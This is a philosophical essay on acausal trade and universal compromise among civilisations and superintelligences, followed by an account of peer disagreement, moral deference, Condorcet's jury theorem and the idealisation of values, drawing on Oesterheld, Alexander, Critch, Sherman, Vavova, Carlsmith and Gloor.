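According to a 2026 proposal, even whole universes might specialise. Laws of physics may differ between universes, making some far better than others at producing particular things. Suppose people who want widgets live in a universe where a unit of resources makes 1 widget or 10 diamonds, while people who want diamonds live in one where it makes 10 widgets or 1 diamond. If each group has 100 units and makes what it wants itself, there are 100 widgets and 100 diamonds. If each group instead makes what the other wants, there are 1,000 widgets and 1,000 diamonds.

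Under the 2026 proposal, advanced civilisations would simulate other universes to find out what cooperators there value, then each fill its own universe with whatever that universe produces best. This avoids the earlier limit, under which two people with linear values could at most double what they had by trading, because that limit assumed that both galaxies were equally suited to both aims. If all the civilisations came to want the same things, they would have nothing left to trade.

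Critics have asked how anyone benefits from goods that can never reach them. They benefit only if they care that the goods exist, as the woman who wants less suffering does. Another critic argued that societies that sacrifice their own prosperity for distant universes will do worse than those that don't, and will become rare. If so, cooperators would have fewer partners, and the double decrease would shrink the trade further.

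### A new policy with the same values

Oesterheld writes that cooperators should in effect adopt a new utility function within their own universe. The woman who cares about suffering can follow this common sum without caring about art, so her values need not merge with the art lovers'. She funds art because she expects art lovers to relieve suffering elsewhere. She would go back to relieving suffering herself if she became convinced that causal decision theory was right, or that nobody distant reasoned as she did. Nora, after her merger, had no such reason to go back to her birds.

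The policy doesn't make anyone's aims kinder either. Oesterheld imagines 20 sadists playing a version of Hofstadter's game in which the payoffs are hours they may spend torturing someone. If they reason alike, it is superrational for them to cooperate, which increases the total amount of torture.

Nora converted to Tom's values so that he would believe her. An agent also has no need to do that here, because distant agents can't observe whether she has converted. Pretending would be equally pointless. If she helps half-heartedly, that is evidence that agents elsewhere do the same, so Oesterheld thinks a cooperator should sincerely try to do as much for others' values as the common sum requires. Coming to care about those values may make this easier, but the argument requires only that she act as though she cared.

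Like an ordinary trade, ECL therefore promises to fulfil a person's values better without changing them. But in an ordinary trade, Victoria can check whether Paul is keeping his side by asking what he has been eating. The woman who funds art sees more suffering around her than there would otherwise have been, and she will never find out whether anyone relieved more of it elsewhere.

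## Whether a universal compromise would be a moral law

Oesterheld's common sum resembles an impartial morality because it gives agents with different values the same aim and lets none of them favour its own values. Some people go further and suggest that all sufficiently reflective agents would adopt one compromise set of preferences, and that this agreement would settle ethics.

### A global trade

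The suggestion goes back at least to a LessWrong discussion under a post by Wei Dai, which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 7 June 2009. The post was about expected utility theory's condition that an agent's preferences about one possible world shouldn't depend on what happens in others. Another participant replied that the condition fails because possible worlds can trade with each other.

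Suppose history is equally likely to produce agent A or agent B, but never both. Whichever exists can produce 4 points by its own values or 10 by the other's. Before it is settled which agent will exist, each can expect 5 points by its own values if both would serve the other's values, but only 2 if both would serve their own. A sceptic objected that A can't do B any good in a world without B. The reply was that people do care about worlds they are absent from, since hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life if, after their own death, everyone else would be tortured.

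A comment, probably by Dai since its writer treats the post's question as his own, took the idea further. Two agents that know each other's source code can adopt a common set of preferences, which amounts to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Agents in different possible worlds could do the same if each had identified the other. The writer asked whether a single "global trade" would then give all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents the same preferences.

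The other participant thought a universal compromise would be a moral law, and inferred that a paperclip maximiser that had wiped out humanity might later bring it back. It would do so because people might instead have built a machine with human values, which would have made some paperclips in return. The weight of human values in the trade would depend on how likely people had been to succeed in building that machine. Dai asked what rule would turn everyone's probabilities, preferences and resources into one compromise, and whether the rule had to be obvious enough to need no discussion. The other participant suggested basing the weights on each agent's control over the world, but did not work out a rule.

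### From a pact to the moral law

The blogger Scott Alexander built a cosmology on a similar idea in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). He published it on 1 April, joking that atheists should speculate about God only on that day because they can say they were kidding. He admitted at the end that he still had to think part of it through. Issa Rice, in an Issawiki commentary of the same title, sees the date as a way to keep deniability and treats the argument as serious.

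Alexander assumes that every logically coherent universe exists, and that simpler ones exist to a greater degree. In each, life leads to a civilisation, which builds a superintelligence that takes control of the universe. These machines can't affect each other, but each can work out which others probably exist and what they want. They could trade favours one at a time, so that a machine that wants paperclips might spare a young civilisation if a machine that protects sentient beings turns an empty star into paperclips elsewhere. Alexander thinks it would be more efficient for the machines to merge, each replacing its values with an average of all the members' values. He holds that joining is always better than staying out, so every sane superintelligence would join.

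The average could weight members by strength. If a paperclip machine had a 60% chance of defeating a thumbtack machine, they might agree to make the two products in a 60–40 mix. (As with Tomasik's paperclips and staples, they would have to write this ratio into the agreement.)

But Alexander suggests that strong members might give weak ones more weight than this, and he explains why with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $5. If it lands tails, he gives you $1 million, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

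0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50

on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs you $5, but only people who would pay even then get the million after tails. A strong machine might be generous to weak ones for the same reason, because it could have been weak itself. The pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, and to a utilitarian, Alexander says, that is the moral law.

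Alexander adds that the merged superintelligence would also look after mortals, because some of its members would have inherited altruistic values from their makers and because some mortals may one day build a new member. Mortals could earn its help by behaving well, perhaps including a simulated life after death. He ends up with an all-knowing being that is identical to the moral law and may reward those who follow it.

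### Why would the strong agree?

Whether a universal compromise would be a moral law depends largely on the move from weighting parties by strength to weighting them equally. A compromise weighted by strength would be an agreement among the powerful, and few utilitarians would recognise it as the moral law.

Suppose chance gives one machine 9 units of resources and another 1, and each machine values x units at √x points. Without sharing, the strong machine gets 3 points and the weak one gets 1, so a machine with an even chance of being either expects 2. If they share equally, each has 5 units, worth about 2.24 points, so both would have agreed in advance to share. But a machine with a 99% chance of being the strong one would have expected 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98 points without sharing, and would have refused. If the machines value resources in proportion to their amount, even a machine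 with equal odds gains nothing by sharing, since it expects 5 units either way.

Rice raises the same difficulty in general terms. Some superintelligences may never have had any chance of being strong, perhaps because their values are very complicated or require them to conserve resources, so a strong machine can't reason that it might have been in their place. Rice also finds it unclear which position of ignorance the members are supposed to bargain from.

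Alexander therefore can't easily get both the equal treatment and the strong members he wants, because the more equally the pact treats its members, the less reason the strong have to join. Adding up everyone's utility also requires a common scale, which the essay doesn't provide.

### One compromise or many?

Supporters of ECL can reach a similar conclusion without assuming that a single machine rules each universe. One of them argued in an online discussion that there is one optimal system of ethics, the compromise between the preferences of all agents who cooperate acausally, and that anyone who departs from it misses out on gains from trade. On this view, a person's own values should hardly affect what she does, because they are one sample from an enormous population.

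A critic replied that agents differ in whose choices correlate with their own. Suppose Ida can help a distant painter, a distant mathematician, or both. She loses 1 point for each one she helps, and each could give her 3 points. Helping the painter makes her 50 percentage points more confident that the painter is helping her, while helping the mathematician makes her only 10 percentage points more confident that the mathematician is. Ida therefore expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points from helping the painter and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 from helping the mathematician, so she should help only the painter. Karl reasons more like the mathematician, so his figures are reversed and he should help only the mathematician. Ida and Karl thus reach different compromises.

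Everyone could reach the same compromise even if agents correlated with each other to different degrees, as long as all the correlations were high enough. In this example, any increase above a third makes help worthwhile, so unequal correlations could still lead everyone to help everyone. The critic thought the correlations had to be exactly equal, which is too strict.

The supporter answered that the agents' choices correlate because they all understand superrationality. The critic accepted superrationality but said he would still defect against the supporter in a single prisoner's dilemma, because he didn't believe their choices correlated. This suggests that two people can accept the theory and apply it differently. The supporter's final advice was to be a simple and unmistakable cooperator, since agents who look for clever exceptions lose more from distant partners than they gain. That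 is a reason to cooperate widely, but it doesn't show that everyone belongs to the same circle.

Treutlein's proof about a common weighted sum gives Ida no reason to help the mathematician. Rice likewise points out that two superintelligences might merge only with each other. He adds that a universal law could consist largely of conditional instructions, such as "take one action if the universe is rich in a certain resource and another if it isn't." Universes that followed the same law might then look quite different, so variety alone would not refute the claim that there is only one compromise.

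### Shared norms without a single bargain

Andrew Critch proposes something less demanding in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). He thinks discussions of acausal trade focus too much on deals between two parties that simulate each other. A civilisation could do better by working out what distant civilisations in general would value, since many of them might then reward it. Civilisations could also settle on norms and refuse to trade with those that break them.

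Simulation is a clumsy way to reach such agreements, because A would have to simulate B simulating A, and so on without end. Critch recommends proofs instead, and cites a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone follows some norm. Suppose each agent will follow the norm if it can prove the conditional "if x is provable, then x is true". In symbols, with ☐ for "it is provable that", the assumption is

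☐(☐x → x) → x

It follows in six steps that everyone follows the norm:

1. If x is true, the conditional is true as well.
2. So if x is provable, the conditional is provable.
3. By assumption, if the conditional is provable, x is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together imply that if x is provable, x is true. This is the conditional itself.
5. The conditional is therefore provable.
6. By the assumption again, x is true.

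The proof works for any norm. Agents of this kind could settle on a ban on the colour green in the same way they could settle on honesty, so the lemma doesn't show which norms to expect.

Critch relies on boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. The norm that you should get someone's consent before entering their home seems deeper to many people than the norm that you should copy each season's fashions, and Critch thinks this is because the first norm protects a boundary. Living things need boundaries to exist, so beings everywhere could probably agree to respect them. By the same norm, aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth. Critch also expects acausal considerations to favour nonviolence, honesty, charity and mercy.

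A norm of this kind requires much less agreement than a merger does. Nora could respect everyone's boundaries and still want only birds. Ida and Karl could both respect the boundaries of the mathematician and the painter, even though Ida and Karl each help only one of the two. But such norms also settle fewer questions, because they restrict what a civilisation may do to others and leave open what it should do with an empty galaxy.

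Critch doesn't claim that the norms are self-enforcing. People often treat each other badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the norms. He also puts off arguing in detail for the importance of boundaries, and a later reviewer found this part of the case far from clear. The reviewer thought that human moral philosophy probably reflects peculiarities of human life, while distant norms may depend on facts we know nothing about. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals, in which case we break a universal norm whenever we draw one. The reviewer also doubted that norm-following machines would be kind to us, because a powerful machine has less to fear from others, humans may not be advanced enough to count, and our treatment of animals may already have marked us as defectors.

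Critch returned to the subject in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* in February 2026. He imagines a very diverse population of intelligent beings who each try to give the same answer to a moral question as all the others. They know the question and the pressures that shape successful civilisations, and must work out what the others will answer. He says that a claim about their answer is not itself a claim that something is good or bad.

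The answer may also depend on the question's wording. In the discussion of *Schelling Goodness*, one commenter considered a civilisation that is happy to steal from outsiders. Its members might agree that most beings would answer "stealing is bad", but find the question unnatural because it combines stealing from one's own group with stealing from outsiders. If asked about each separately, they might expect everyone to converge on the view that the first is bad and the second is good.

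### What would go into the average?

Rice finds it plausible that most superintelligences will follow something like a universal law. He disagrees with Alexander mainly about the law's content, which he expects to look mostly alien to us.

One reason to doubt that a universal compromise would be a moral law is that its members would be whichever machines came to power. Most civilisations may fail to give their machines the values they intended, and instead give them goals that only looked right at the time of programming. Suppose this happens in 90 universes out of 100. If each universe's machine gets equal weight, only 10% of the total goes to values that any civilisation meant to pass on. The botched values may still partly resemble the intended ones, but the pact cannot correct them, because a machine with botched values has as much to offer as any other.

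Rice also asks who counts in the pact. If every entity counts, those that multiply get a larger share, just as a bargainer can gain by copying itself. Counting only one superintelligence per universe would remove the incentive to multiply, but a universe with a trillion inhabitants would then count no more than a universe with ten, which conflicts with the utilitarian goal of maximising total utility.

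Other machines might never join. Rice doubts that a machine that starts with causal decision theory would change itself into one that trades acausally. It would probably adopt an improved version of its original theory that still ignores agents it can't affect. Its universe would then be isolated, and no member of the pact would have any reason to care about it. Alexander could say that such a machine isn't sane, but that would make acausal trade part of his definition of sanity. There may also be universes where several machines compete and none has full control.

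The supporter of a single ECL morality gives some reasons to expect a more familiar result. Beings that are small compared with their surroundings have to learn, and reward and punishment may be a common way of learning. If so, many beings may care about happiness and suffering. He also notes that reducing suffering conflicts with almost no moral theory on Earth, while most other aims have opponents. But a being that dislikes its own suffering may be indifferent to everyone else's. He would also give powerful beings more weight than weak ones, which moves the compromise further from utilitarianism.

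### A prudent bargain or a moral truth

Even a pact that every agent joined might not be a moral truth. Dai draws this distinction in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014). One of his alternatives is that most intelligent beings have similar preferences because there are facts about what everyone should value, and advanced civilisations discover them. He explicitly excludes the case where they have merged their preferences through "some kind of grand acausal bargain".

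An outside observer might be unable to tell a universal compromise from a moral law. For example, two machines might each leave a habitable star system untouched, one because it expects distant aliens to return the favour and the other because it values the civilisation that might arise there. They would behave differently only if the aliens stopped returning the favour.

Dai's remaining alternatives give moral truth a smaller role. Facts about what to value may exist but only partly determine what beings do. There may only be facts about how each being should turn its feelings and intuitions into preferences. People may have no guide except what they would settle on after reflection, or reflection may lead the same person to different conclusions depending on details such as whether they drank coffee first. Finally, there may be no facts about rationality either, so that no decision theory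 is better than any other.

A universal bargain could happen whichever of these views is true, but if there are no facts about rationality, an agent that refuses to join makes no mistake. The argument for joining therefore depends on a fact about how to pursue one's values. Because it doesn't depend on any fact about which values to have, its success wouldn't be evidence that such facts exist.

Contractarians, who hold that moral rules are the ones agents would agree to, might still call the bargain morality. For those who ground this agreement in mutual benefit, as Gauthier does, a bargain that benefited everyone would have as much authority as morality can have. But hens would still depend on the members' goodwill for protection. The terms also depend on who the members are. If most of them resembled Oesterheld's sadists, a bargain could be prudent for each member and still fill the universe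 with torture. Someone who hated torture might even have to join the bargain to reduce torture elsewhere, but that would give her no reason to think torture had become good.

If the woman who funds art so that others will relieve suffering has reasoned correctly, she knows roughly what distant agents want and how closely their thinking matches hers, and she has found that funding art is her best way to reduce suffering. She can't conclude from this that art matters for its own sake, or that she was wrong to care only about suffering.

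Her position would be harder to interpret if she had rewritten her values, as Alexander's superintelligences do. She would then keep funding art even if all her partners vanished, as would someone who had discovered that art is valuable. (One participant in the 2009 discussion thought rewriting was unnecessary, since a merger is only a way of describing agents that cooperate.) Critch expects some beings to follow a widespread norm as a means and others to value it for its own sake, and notes that either attitude can turn into the other over time. So we can't tell from how firmly an agent holds a value whether it came from insight or from a deal. To find out whether art deserves her concern, the woman would have to ask why so many others value it. She can't learn this from the bargain, because it gives an art lover with excellent reasons no more weight than a machine that loves art because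 of a programming error.

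## Other people's values as evidence about what to value

Suppose the woman who funds art came to think that art lovers had noticed something she had missed. She would then be treating their values as evidence, which would give her a reason to care about art itself. That reason would depend only on whether they were likely to be right. It would hold even if distant art lovers never learned of her change or relieved any suffering in return.

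### When an equal disagrees

Philosophers usually approach the problem through disagreements about plain facts. Vavova's *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014) describes two friends who split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each owes $43, and the other gets $49. They have split many bills before, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Nearly everyone thinks that both should now be less confident in their answers.

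The friends are epistemic peers on this question, meaning each thinks that if they disagree, they are equally likely to be mistaken. On the equal-weight view, you should give a peer's opinion about as much weight as your own. Benjamin Sherman, in *Epistemology of Disagreement and the Moral Non-Conformist*, applies this view to degrees of confidence, following a proposal by the philosopher Adam Elga. If you are 60% confident of a claim and your peer is 30% confident, you should both move to 45%. If your friend is twice as likely as you to be right, her opinion counts double, and you should move to (0.6 + 2 × 0.3)/3 = 40%. If you are nine times as likely as she is to be right, you should drop only to 57%.

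When you judge how reliable your friend is, you have to set aside your own answer and the reasoning that led to it. Otherwise you could argue that because the answer is $43 and she said $49, she must have made a mistake, and you could dismiss any number of experts the same way.

### McGrath's argument

Sarah McGrath applied this reasoning in 2008 to the moral questions that people dispute most fiercely. She uses a test from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, under which a belief fails if it conflicts with someone else's and you have no more reason to suspect that the other person is wrong than that you are. She argues that our beliefs about these questions fail the test and so don't amount to knowledge.

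A belief can pass even if the public is divided over it. Many people reject evolution, but the experts agree, and we know who the experts are. McGrath thinks we can't identify moral experts this way. We have no independent and uncontroversial check on who gets moral questions right, and philosophers who have examined the questions thoroughly still disagree.

Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, accepts some version of the equal-weight view but rejects the claim that we should regard everyone as a peer on moral questions. If everyone were a peer, people would have to become less confident about some questions and far more confident about others. In a 2014 Gallup poll, Americans were divided on abortion, but a large majority thought human cloning was wrong. Going by that poll, Sherman would have to suspend judgement about abortion and become highly confident that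 cloning is wrong, though he had tentatively believed that there was nothing inherently wrong with it. If he counted everyone alive, he would have to doubt that women should be treated as equals, and if he also counted the dead, he might have to doubt that slavery was wrong. Treating everyone as a peer would also imply that, if propaganda spreads moral views faster than careful argument does, propaganda is the better way to find the right answer.

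King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argued that McGrath's key premise was poorly supported and probably false. In reply, McGrath conceded that abolitionists had good reason to think they were better placed than their opponents, since profits from the slave trade could distort people's judgement. But she asked whether anyone could point to a current controversy in which one side was so clearly at a disadvantage.

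Sherman gives same-sex marriage and the equality of women as examples. He thinks you can claim an advantage over your opponents if most people with a view on the matter agree that it is an advantage, even those who lack it would probably agree on reflection, and you can explain why they haven't noticed that they lack it. A degree in ethics may not qualify, because opponents can reply that a virtuous upbringing is better training. Being willing to consider that you are wrong does qualify, because even if too much thinking harms moral judgement, people who never reconsider their views will almost certainly keep any mistakes they start with.

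On this approach, a reformer has to show that most open-minded people agree with her, not that most of her allies are open-minded. Suppose 1,000 people oppose a reform and 500 support it, but only 50 of the opponents and 100 of the supporters have seriously considered that they might be wrong. Although she is outnumbered two to one overall, two thirds of the people whose opinions should count most agree with her.

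Sherman admits that he has no hard evidence that his opponents are more dogmatic than his allies, and that his failure to notice defects in his own thinking is weak evidence that it has none. He therefore treats each explanation of a disagreement as a hypothesis to test. For example, he wonders whether some people oppose physician-assisted suicide because they are uncomfortable thinking about their own deaths. If so, people who have to face death should be more likely to approve of assisted suicide. Until he knows more, he might vote to legalise it in his own state, but he would be much less certain about a constitutional right to it.

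### Why the deepest disagreements may count least

Vavova argues that if two people disagree deeply enough, neither has grounds for calling the other a peer. She doesn't try to show that one side has an advantage. Suppose you disagree with three people about abortion. Ann shares all your other moral views. Beth disagrees with you about many other moral questions. Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees with you about every moral question.

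To judge how reliable Ann, Beth and Clarisse are, you have to set aside whatever you dispute with each of them. You can still point to many moral questions on which Ann seems to judge well, but no such questions remain for Clarisse. You therefore have good reason to treat Ann as a peer, less reason to treat Beth as one, and no reason to treat Clarisse as one, so Ann's disagreement should trouble you most.

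King had objected to this kind of argument, saying that you can't ignore someone just because you don't know how reliable she is. On his view, you may dismiss an opinion only if you have good reason to think you are better placed than the person who holds it. Vavova replies that this demand would lead to doubt about everything. If Zelda disagreed with you about every subject, moral or not, then setting aside the disputed matters would leave you with no way to show that you are more reliable than she is, and you would have to give up all your beliefs. Vavova prefers a weaker rule: you must revise your belief if you have good independent grounds for thinking that the other person is equally likely to be right.

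Sherman is unconvinced by a similar argument from Elga. He says that if you can't tell how good Clarisse's judgement is, it doesn't follow that you should give it no weight. You still have to ask what led her so far astray and why it didn't mislead you. If you can't answer, you know that people can be badly wrong about morality and have no reason to think you are an exception.

Vavova concludes only that the theory of peer disagreement doesn't settle whether you may be confident that Clarisse is wrong, and that this depends on the rest of your evidence. So deep disagreement removes one reason to doubt your values without giving you a new reason to trust them.

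Vavova also thinks that peers disagree about morality less often than they appear to. Two people may disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters murder. The proportion of peers on each side also matters. If 50 of your 100 peers agree with you, you should probably suspend judgement, but if 70 do, you can remain fairly confident. The hard cases are those in which friends with similar outlooks disagree about, say, euthanasia, or thoughtful philosophers disagree about moral principles. She thinks we should suspend judgement about some of these. In these cases the evidence is unclear and people have strong personal reasons to favour one answer, so we should have been cautious even before we found anyone who disagreed.

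There may still be a right answer. Enoch (2008) concludes in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that disagreement by itself carries almost no weight against moral realism.

### Doubting oneself and deferring to others

Suppose Nora believes it is permissible to leave her plot wild while families nearby go hungry, and Tom believes it is wrong. Nora could keep her belief but hold it less confidently, suspend judgement, or adopt Tom's belief because he holds it. Fritz points out in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement* that only the last of these is moral deference, which means holding a moral belief on the basis of someone else's.

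Many philosophers think there is something wrong with moral deference even when it leads to a true belief. Alison Hills argues that we should aim at moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in our own words why a claim is true and to apply the reasons to similar cases. If Nora takes Tom's word for it, she may not know whether she should also give up her flower beds. Robert Howell adds that people who adopt a moral belief through deference often lack the accompanying feelings and motives that a virtuous person would have.

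Hills thinks that for similar reasons Nora shouldn't change her mind merely because Tom disagrees. His disagreement can't explain why leaving the plot wild would be wrong. Fritz replies by imagining two thinkers, Ephraim and Wanda, who both form their moral beliefs by thinking carefully about the reasons. Wanda also becomes slightly less confident if she learns that she disagrees with most people who have thought about a question for longer than she has. She can still understand everything that Ephraim understands and act for the same reasons. Suspending judgement can also help someone who wants to understand, because it removes a belief that may be false before she thinks further.

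Fritz's distinction matters for people who want to improve their values and not only their moral beliefs. Nora might defer to Tom and sincerely believe that hungry families matter for their own sake, yet still care only about birds. Tom's testimony would then have changed her beliefs about what is valuable but not her values. To change her values, she may have to spend time at the food bank, or at least see for herself why the families matter.

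### What a majority shows

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how much a majority can reveal. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. Suppose 101 judges answer independently, and each is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of this is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. The sum is about 0.98. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.02.

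| Chance that each judge is right | One judge | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |

A large majority is therefore excellent evidence for its answer if people tend to be right, and equally good evidence for the opposite answer if they tend to be wrong. In most subjects, we can look at people's record to find out which. We can't easily do this for morality because, as McGrath points out, we have no independent check on moral judgement.

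The judges must also be independent, and people who grew up together rarely are. Suppose a society's upbringing has a 3/4 chance of pointing its members towards the right answer, so that each gets it with probability 0.7, and a 1/4 chance of misleading them, so that each gets it with probability 0.3. Each person is still right 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the time. But the majority of 101 people is now right only about 75% of the time, because it almost always goes the way the upbringing pointed. Asking a million more people from the same society would not help. Nora would learn more from a few people who had reached the same view from different starting points.

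Independence also affects whether averaging makes sense. Suppose 61 of the 101 judges answer yes and put the probability of yes at 60%, while the other 40 answer no and put it at 40%. The average is about 52%. But if they judged independently and were equally likely to be right whichever answer was correct, each yes multiplies the odds of yes by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each no divides them by 1.5. The 21 extra votes for yes then raise the odds to about 5,000 to 1 for an onlooker who started at 50%, who should now be more than 99.9% confident. If the judges shared the upbringing just described, the same onlooker should be only 75% confident.

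Sherman makes a related point on behalf of people who reject nearly everyone else's moral views. Most members of a majority haven't reached their view independently, so a dissenter who has thought the question through doesn't have to treat all of them as peers. Their agreement is still some evidence for the view. For example, some students would probably speak up if a philosophy teacher's argument sounded wrong, so their silence is mild evidence that the argument is sound.

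He worries that the equal-weight view would nevertheless hold back moral progress. He imagines Harvey, who lives in the north-eastern United States in the late 19th century and thinks there is nothing wrong with two men living as though they were married. Nearly everyone disagrees, including people as educated and open-minded as Harvey. If Harvey is 90% confident in his view and each of 99 peers gives it a 5% chance of being right, the average is about 6%. Harvey would then have to regard his view as almost certainly false. If he cared about acting rightly, he would never live by it, and his neighbours would never see the result.

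Sherman suggests a minimum level of confidence in one's own sincere view, so that a dissenter can always treat it as an open question. But the same rule would let Raskolnikov, the character in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* who thinks great men may commit murder, treat his view as an open question too. Sherman answers that dissenters should experiment cautiously, since by their own estimate they may well be wrong. For example, Harvey can get to know men who live as couples, while Raskolnikov should start with acts far less serious than murder.

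### Averaging beliefs and averaging values

Averaging people's beliefs about what is valuable can give the same result as averaging their values. Suppose Nora and Tom both think there is a fact about how much a nesting pair of birds matters, and that a pair is worth either 10 boxes of vegetables or 2. Nora is 80% confident of the higher figure, so she expects a pair to be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 boxes. Tom is only 20% confident of it, so he expects 3.6. If they treat each other as peers and both move to 50%, each expects 6. They would also have reached 6 if they had no beliefs about such a fact, but valued a pair at 8.4 and 3.6 boxes and averaged those values equally.

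The difference appears when they learn something new. Suppose they are convinced by an argument that was four times as likely to convince them if the lower figure were right. Neighbours who averaged their beliefs should now be 20% confident of the higher figure and value a pair at 3.6 boxes. Neighbours who merged their values still count a pair as 6 boxes, because they never claimed that 6 was correct.

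Everyone measures confidence on the same scale from 0 to 1, which also seems to make beliefs easier to average, but the problem of scale returns when people act on their averaged beliefs. The neighbours measured everything in boxes and valued a pair of birds at 6 boxes. If they measure in pairs of birds instead, a box is worth either 0.1 or 0.5 of a pair. With 50% confidence in each value, they expect a box to be worth 0.3 of a pair, which makes a pair worth about 3.3 boxes.

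People can also compromise on beliefs without splitting the difference. The philosopher Sarah Moss proposes that two people should settle on the degree of confidence with the highest expected epistemic value, averaged over both of them. Epistemic value is a score for how close a degree of confidence comes to the truth. If both use the same score, and each expects her own opinion to do best by it, the compromise is the midpoint. But people can reasonably use different scores, because some mind confident mistakes more than others do, and then the compromise may not be the midpoint.

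Suppose one person is 60% confident of a claim and penalizes error by the square of the distance from the truth. The other is 30% confident and uses a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as someone approaches certainty in a falsehood. On Moss's proposal, they should settle on about 40%, closer to the person with the harsher penalty. The result depends on the relative size of the two penalties. If the second person uses logarithms to base 2 instead of natural logarithms, she still expects 30% to score best, but the compromise moves to about 37%.

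*Epistemic Value and Epistemic Compromise* (2013), a reply to Moss, raises two problems for her model and finds her reasons for giving up the midpoint not fully convincing. Her proposal still shows that a compromise on beliefs can depend on what people value, since they have to decide how bad each kind of error is.

### Evidence about one's own reflection

If there is no moral truth, the art lovers can't have discovered that art matters regardless of what anyone thinks. But their values may still be evidence of what the woman would value after reflection.

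Suppose Nora thinks there is a 50% chance that, after full reflection, she would care about hungry families for their own sake. She learns that Uma, who also used to care only about birds, has reflected at length and now cares about families too. If Nora thinks there is a 90% chance that she and Uma would reach the same conclusion, she should now be 90% confident that she would care about families. If that chance is 50%, Nora should stay at 50%. If it is 30%, because the two tend to react in opposite ways, she should become less confident.

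If there were a moral truth, Nora could learn from people quite unlike her, provided they were good at finding it. Without one, other people's values are evidence about her idealised values only if their reflection is connected with hers, no matter how many people there are or how thoughtful they are. To dismiss Clarisse's values as irrelevant, Nora would only need to show that her own reflection would not lead to them, even if Clarisse reasons well.

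This assumes there is a definite fact about where Nora would end up. Joe Carlsmith doubts there always is one, though he leans towards the view that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for them. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human could understand. The present Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, but the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has just become alien to him.

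It is also unclear which experiences should count as part of reflection. Suppose a novel reliably turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Altruists who read it will think it opened their eyes, while those who haven't will think it brainwashes people. One possible rule excludes any influence that would have worked whatever its message, such as an orator who could convince people of anything. This rule would also exclude ordinary attachments, such as love of one's home town, since people who grew up in another town would usually have loved that one instead. If the candidate procedures for reflection lead to different values and none is uniquely correct, the person's idealised values are indeterminate.

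Carlsmith considers letting the person's own attitudes settle which procedure is right. Her present attitudes may be confused or in conflict, which is why she wanted to idealise them. Relying on her idealised attitudes is circular, because she has to know which procedure is right before she can find out what those attitudes are.

He also objects that the view is too passive. People who leave it to a hypothetical self to say what they value may overlook choices that only they can make. He thinks a hypothetical self has only the authority a person gives it, and that she has to create herself partly through what she decides now. So even if Nora knew for certain how she would reflect, that might not settle what to value, because she would still have to decide how much the prediction should count.

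### Under-defined values

Lukas Gloor discusses the same difficulty in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He calls a person's values under-defined if there is no single correct answer to what she values, even given all the facts about her. This is a matter of degree. Suppose Nora could run her reflection 100 times under slightly different conditions. Her values on this point would be fairly well defined if she came to care about families in 97 of the runs, but not if she did so in 52. In the second case, Nora could at most learn from Uma's example some of the ways her own reflection might go.

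For his own reflection, Gloor would like a comfortable place to think, a very capable AI adviser that tries not to push any values, and simulated copies of himself who could live through different intellectual histories. One copy might read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer before discovering LessWrong, and another might read them afterwards.

Even there, he would have to make choices that could affect the outcome. If he reflected alone for years, loneliness might distort his judgement. If he brought friends, he might come to sympathise with their values or try to impress them. The order of the arguments and the adviser's wording could also matter. Safe from the world's emergencies, he might feel less drawn to a life of solving them. So other people could both give him evidence about his idealised values and help determine what those values were.

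Some people reflect on their values conservatively, guarding the convictions they already have against change. Others reflect open-mindedly and hold off from forming convictions until they have learned as much as possible. Gloor doesn't think the open-minded approach is always better, even though it sounds safer. An open-minded person must still decide how to set up her reflection, whom to listen to and when to stop, and these decisions require convictions of their own. She may have better intuitions about whether suffering matters than about how to arrange a series of thought experiments in virtual reality. If she never forms any convictions, her reflection may never end.

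A conservative reflector has the opposite problem. If she keeps a belief that she would have dropped after hearing one more argument, she loses something by her own standards. Gloor therefore advises most people to avoid both extremes. If moral realism were true, people should become more conservative once they knew enough to recognise the right answers. If it is false, there may be no ideal time to make up one's mind. Nora could reasonably decide today that she will always care about birds and leave open how much she will care about anything else.

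### Does discussion change moral judgements?

People can also learn from each other's values by talking. In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami asked people to judge dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. Participants judged each case privately, discussed it in groups of four or five and gave a joint verdict, then judged it privately again.

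In the first experiment, people met face to face. The groups accepted rule-breaking for the greater good more often than their members did when judging alone, both before and after the discussion. A second experiment, held online, found the same difference between groups and individuals. It also found that people were less anxious during and after the discussion than before it. The researchers suggest that sharing a decision makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a moral rule.

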